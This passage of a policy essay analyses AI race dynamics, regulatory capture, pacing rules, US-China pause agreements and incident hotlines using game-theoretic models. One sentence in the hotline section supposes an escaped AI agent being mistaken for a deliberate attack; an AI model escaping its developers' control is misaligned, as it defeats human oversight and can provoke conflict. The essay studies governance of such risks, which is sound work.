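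Karpf mostly objects to who writes and enforces the rule, and he wants more regulation rather than less. His claim that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself was already a little unfair in September, when Amodei called on governments to require embedded evaluators. It is less fair to the November essay, in which Amodei wants the government to be able to block training and releases. The point about pay is harder to answer, and it also applies to government inspectors.

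Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and discuss how labs should structure their safety talks until "real leadership" arrives in Washington. Without an exemption, labs could still discuss test methods and incidents. But these talks are a poor substitute for a law on pace, because the labs' lawyers would tell them to avoid discussing a common speed.

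### Bad motives and good rules

If a helmet manufacturer had lobbied the hockey league to make helmets compulsory only to sell more of them, the players' problem would have been just as real, and the rule would have solved it just as well. But the league would have been wise to check that the rule didn't require that manufacturer's brand.

The charge of capture can also be true of a lab's motive. If Anthropic wanted a law only to hold back its competitors, its support would no longer be evidence that it feels trapped in a race. It might even prefer racing to mutual care, and then the second premise would be false of Anthropic. The other labs could still be trapped, and a rule could still free them. A bad motive is a reason to read the draft law closely, especially the parts its sponsors wrote.

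President Trump has raised nearly the opposite doubt, asking why AI leaders would want regulation that, strongly implemented, would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". A rule could protect the leaders if it is weak or ruin them if it is harsh, so the two suspicions can't both be right about the same rule.

### Rules that spare small developers

The usual reply to Sacks is to spare smaller companies by setting a revenue threshold. California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The $20 million burden above would be at most 4 percent of such a company's revenue, and a start-up would spend nothing. A company just below the threshold would have a reason to stay there, but legislators could phase in the duties as revenue grows.

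Thresholds make a law less effective at ensuring safety. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially those anyone can download and modify. The more developers a law exempts to avoid protecting the leading developers, the more it depends on the exempt ones being harmless.

A speed limit can also avoid holding back followers if it takes the form of a ceiling on capability. The government could set the ceiling at the leader's present level and raise it at half of top speed, instead of halving everyone's speed. A follower that started a year behind and developed at top speed would catch up after two years. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy is similar, since the firm that is behind races until it catches up.

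The main reply to Karpf is to keep the decision away from the labs. Regulators would still need the labs' evidence, however, and experiments on voting suggest that people cooperate more under rules they have chosen. A reasonable compromise would let labs comment on how to measure progress while an independent body set the limit. That body could also be captured, particularly if its staff hoped to work for the labs later, so it should publish its reasons and restrict staff moves to the labs.

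### Telling restraint from a cartel

Four tests can help a reader judge a particular proposal.

| Test | Sign of mutual restraint | Sign of a cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit? | A body the labs neither appoint nor fund | The labs, or a committee they choose |
| Who may enter? | Anyone who meets a safety standard | Only incumbents, or firms that use the incumbents' methods |
| What happens to prices? | Existing models keep getting cheaper | Prices for the same capability stop falling |
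| Does the leader bear a cost? | It gives up some of its lead or profit | Its lead lengthens and its profit grows |

The price test works because a lab that pauses training can use the idle chips to serve customers. Genuine restraint should therefore lower the price of existing models, if anything, whereas a cartel would also restrict the supply of those models to raise their price. A chip shortage or a surge in demand could raise prices too, so the test should compare them with the prices of similar models from companies outside the rule.

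A leading developer's loss from regulation should be measured after subtracting any gain from weaker competition. Amodei writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead, and its six-week training delay looks like another sacrifice. These unilateral steps are evidence about Anthropic's motives, but a law it supports could still leave it further ahead.

A private pact on speed fails the first test. Amodei's outline for legislation does better if Congress or an independent agency sets the limits. It has more trouble with the last test, because a 60-to-90-day wait for every developer's new models would tend to preserve the leader's position. OpenAI's proposed thresholds might let followers catch up while the leader proves that its safeguards work. Even a rule that fails the last test could be better than a race if the danger is great enough. The government could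 also tax away some of the leader's extra profit.

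## Developers whom the rule does not reach

An American law can bind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not a lab in Beijing. Those three can count on one another's restraint, but each still competes with a lab that the law does not restrict.

A shared rule can still help if it doesn't reach every developer. In the earlier five-lab example, being 90 percent sure that each rival would be careful was just short of the confidence a lab needed to be careful itself. If a rule reliably binds four of the five, each of those four has only one rival left to doubt, and 90 percent confidence in that rival is more than enough. But if the fifth lab is certain to race and can keep up, each bound lab gets 0 by being careful and would get 4 by racing, so all four would want to escape the rule.

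That payoff of 0 assumes the outsider can overtake the careful labs. An outsider that starts far behind needs time to do so, and careful labs can use that time.

### A lead as a budget for delay

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of authoritarian states, above all China. Berkowitz reports that Amodei thinks a longer delay would let Chinese projects take the lead.

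Suppose the bound labs are six months ahead of a rival that continues at full speed. If they stop completely, the rival catches up in 6 months. If they continue at half speed, it takes 12 months, and at three-quarters speed 24. In every case the labs have given up six months of progress by the time the rival catches up, so they can delay by a total of six months before losing their lead, either all at once or spread over a longer period. Anthropic's six-week training delay would use up about a quarter of that lead. If each 60-to-90-day wait in Amodei's outline for legislation delayed the next model by its full length, two or three waits would use up all of it.

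Amodei also wrote that "even an extra year or two" for alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. A six-month lead doesn't provide that much time, so his reasoning requires either a longer lead or an agreement with China.

### Rivals that copy

The budget may be larger than it looks, because followers learn from leaders. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) extends the earlier model of racing labs to a leading country and a follower. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader, and its copying slows as the gap closes because there is less left to copy.

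For example, a follower might be six units behind and advance by 1 unit a month, of which 0.2 comes from its own research and 0.8 from copying. Once the gap has halved, copying adds only 0.4 units a month. If the leader stops, Gan's formula gives the follower about 12 months to catch up, twice the raw lead of six months. If the leader instead kept advancing at 0.2 units a month, its lead would keep shrinking but it would never lose first place.

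Gan's main scenario also assumes a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project, which estimated the lead at four to eight months. They are judgments made for a worked example, not measurements, and the room for a domestic slowdown depends heavily on them.

Even with this extra room, the foreign rival rules out the policy that looked best for three American labs on their own, a common rule putting only 0.06 percent of computing power into capability research. At that pace, the United States would lose its lead to a racing foreign follower after about 14 months.

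The table shows how other policies for the leading country perform in Gan's scenario while the follower races. The third column assumes that the first country to finish the takeoff period somehow ends the danger from the other, and the last column drops that assumption.

| Policy of the leading country | Catastrophe caused by the leader | Catastrophe caused by the follower | Total | Total if the follower stays dangerous |
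|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 67% | 13% | 80% | 99% |
| Pause for 12 months and do safety research | 19% | 10% | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of computing power for capability, 25% for safety | 11% | 31% | 41% | 86% |
| 2.5% for capability, 5% for safety | 24% | 33% | 57% | 83% |
| Use only older models for research | 51% | 36% | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 49% | 47% | 97% | 99% |

(Some totals differ from the sum of their parts because of rounding.)

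The last two policies are worse than racing. If the leader had no foreign rival, they would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 68 and 65 percent respectively. But they slow the leader mostly near the end, when models are most dangerous, and the follower can then catch up with dangerous models of its own. The rule on older models resembles Amodei's proposed wait before a model may help build its successor. Other parts of his outline might offset the problem, but its drafters should check whether the wait slows American labs most when models are most dangerous.

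The first two columns also show danger shifting from developers the rule covers to those it doesn't. A steady limit of 2.5 percent cuts the leader's contribution from 67 to 24 percent, while the follower's rises from 13 to 33 percent.

### Open weights and refusals to sign

Some developers publish their model weights for anyone to download. A law can forbid a domestic company from publishing the weights of its next model, but it can't recall copies people have already downloaded. The most capable open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leading American models by months, so the problems of open weights and foreign rivals largely overlap.

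Open publication also helps other followers copy. In Gan's scenario, halving the rate of copying lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to about 15, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. A domestic rule that made labs guard their weights and methods could therefore offset some of the delay it causes. It would conflict with the earlier idea of slowing domestic labs by having them share all their capability findings.

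Unlike its own country's law, a pledge binds a lab only if the lab signs it. The number of labs that refuse matters less than how far the most advanced of them is behind the signatories. If ten small labs that were two years behind refused, the signatories would still have plenty of room to slow down, but if one equally advanced lab refused, they would have none. Google's absence from the Paris Call is therefore a bigger gap than the absence of many smaller companies would be.

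Keeping a lead also doesn't stop other labs from releasing a dangerous capability. If covered labs hold back a model because it could help criminals hack hospitals, an uncovered lab may release a similar one several months later. The hospitals can use those months to fix their software, but only if someone warns them.

### The suicide region

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a much bleaker account of two rival states. It assumes that:

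- Two identical players, such as the United States and China, can each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the game ends when one does.
- The AGI is safe with a probability that rises with the time spent on safety research.
- If it is safe, whoever deployed it takes nearly the whole prize.
- If it is unsafe, both players suffer the same loss.

Suppose the prize is worth 60, deployment costs 10, the chance of safety is one-half and a disaster would cost each player 100. The player that deploys first can expect 30 from the prize, minus 50 for the risk of disaster and 10 for deployment, or −30. The other player gets no prize but bears the same risk, so it can expect −50. A player therefore does 20 points better by deploying first than by coming second, even though it expects to lose either way.

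Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region", which runs from 20 to 120 in this example. If a disaster would cost each player 200, the two payoffs fall to −80 and −100, but the difference is still 20. The region now runs from 20 to 220. Tan concludes that a worse potential catastrophe doesn't deter the race, and that neither a limited disaster nor a voluntary pause is likely to stop it.

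This conclusion depends on each player assuming that the other will deploy. If neither deploys, both get 0, which is better than −30. A player that was sure its rival would hold back would therefore hold back too, so the suicide region looks like another assurance game. With the first set of numbers, a player needs to be only 40 percent sure that its rival will never deploy in order to hold back. With the larger disaster, 20 percent is enough. A larger catastrophe therefore does encourage restraint once a player has some confidence in the other.

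Tan assumes by default that the rival will accelerate, which may well be right for two states that can't monitor each other's laboratories. Reliable monitoring would help early in the race by showing each state that the other was still far from AGI. Near the end it could backfire, because a state that learned it was about to lose might rush out an unsafe system.

Tan proposes two ways out:

1. **Liability.** Whoever deploys must first post collateral, and loses it if the system lacks an independent safety certificate. Taking the money in advance partly answers the earlier objection that nobody could sue after an existential disaster. The paper sets the amount at twice one player's loss from a catastrophe, or 200 in the first example, which would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for the two players together. (Half that amount would be enough to close the suicide region.) Tan admits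 that no company or state could post such a sum, but a smaller one would still narrow the region.
2. **Sharing the prize.** In the first example, the region closes if the loser receives about 45 percent of the prize. With an equal split, neither player gains anything by being first.

Both are difficult for states, which have no court above them to hold the collateral. A winner as dominant as Tan assumes could also refuse to share. The outlook improves if winning is worth less than Tan assumes. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, countries could keep a moratorium out of self-interest because a safe loser still did fairly well.

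### An agreement that expires

Gan's model gives a country a good reason to seek an agreement even if it is willing to pause alone. A 12-month pause by both countries leaves a 27 percent probability of catastrophe, barely better than the 29 percent from a pause by the leader alone. But the leader can't pause alone for more than 12 months without losing its lead. Two countries that pause together can continue for 24 months, which brings the probability down to 7 percent, or for 36 months, which brings it to 2.3. (All these figures again assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the 24-month joint pause leaves a 79 percent probability.)

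In the example Gan uses to study cheating, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if it succeeds, and the other gets 0.6. If inspectors catch it in time, the other country restarts and both get 1. Even if inspectors have only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time, secretly advancing is worth about 2.5 on average, no more than complying.

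Catching the cheat in time is harder. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret program that starts later has more computing power. The follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's level if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months after one year of compliance, and 5.7 months after two. Faster detection costs more, and after about 19 months inspections cost more than the countries gain from cooperating.

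That date moves a lot with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | When the agreement stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Before it starts |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | Month 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Before it starts |

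Gan chose the payoffs and inspection costs for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. The direction of the result is more believable, and it poses a problem for the AI Futures Project's proposal that the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. A pause that long would need much cheaper inspections or a limit on new chips as well.

Extreme danger can also weaken the agreement. Gan tried the example with the main scenario's risks, in which a race has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At first the leader would rather let a cheater win than restart the race, so its threat to restart isn't credible. The threat becomes credible after about six months of safety research, but inspections become too expensive about four months later.

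### Handing over the lead or taking a first step

David Sacks and others in Silicon Valley argue that slowing down lets adversaries with no such qualms catch up. President Trump expressed a similar worry in September, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The objection holds for any rule that delays American labs by more than their lead. It is much weaker against a rule that delays them by less, and it doesn't apply to security requirements that make copying harder. China may also drive the race less than the objectors claim. In the Bloomberg column *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) notes that American labs often say China leaves them no choice, although the fiercest pressure seems to come from one another. A domestic rule could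 remove that pressure without China's help.

Others doubt that any country can stop the technology for long. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that somebody will build whatever can be built. This is a stronger objection to an indefinite pause than to a slowdown meant to get safeguards ready first.

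Amodei treats domestic restraint as a step towards a wider agreement. His plan starts with embedded evaluators, then moves to coordination among companies in democracies, and then to an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, though he doesn't insist on that order. The strongest practical argument for the plan is that a government whose domestic labs already admit inspectors can offer China a tested procedure and will know more about what inspectors are likely to miss.

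Visible restraint might also reassure a rival country. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could reduce the risk that a rival starts a preventive war to stop it from gaining a decisive advantage through AI. The rival might only need to believe that American restraint would last until the strategic situation changed. But a domestic law reassures China only if China can check that American labs obey it and that the US government isn't running a secret project.

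American restraint could bring an agreement closer if China would slow down once it was reassured. If China would race anyway, the same restraint would use up the American lead and gain only extra safety work at home. A law could limit that loss by relaxing its limits on the pace of development whenever the closest developer outside its reach came within, say, three months of the American labs. The labs would then have a reason to exaggerate Chinese progress, so someone else should measure the gap.

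### The hotline and the proposed agreements

The United States proposed an AI incident alert system to China on September 20, 2026, and kept chip export controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Within a week, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue. In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Wu (2026) calls the one-page Chinese statement light on details.

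Each government could use the channel to tell the other about a serious incident it chose to report. This could prevent a dangerous mistake, such as treating an escaped AI agent as a deliberate attack. Neither government would learn from these reports how fast the other's labs were moving. Public statements don't specify who will staff the channel, which incidents count or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

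Earlier hotlines between the United States and China have a poor record. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that calls went unanswered after the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade and after a midair collision near Hainan in 2001. Silence on the new channel could therefore mean either that no incident had occurred or that one had and nobody wanted to discuss it.

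The dialogue could reveal a little more. On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Each would learn which tests the other considered useful, but not whether its labs had run them. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, think the talks should stay this modest and avoid anything like an arms-control deal. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, similarly find that such dialogues last when meetings are regular and the scope is narrow. This advice would help keep the two sides talking, but a narrow exchange can't give either the assurance it would need before slowing down.

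The global pact proposed by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, would commit countries to keeping humans in control of AI. Governments would know what each signatory had promised, but to check whether it was keeping the promise, they would need an agreed test of human control and a right to inspect. Such a test would be much harder to write than a limit on chips.

On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Independent overseers could tell each country whether the others were complying, which the hotline can't do. But they would need access to laboratories and data centers in both the United States and China, and neither country signed even the Paris Call, which asked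 for far less.
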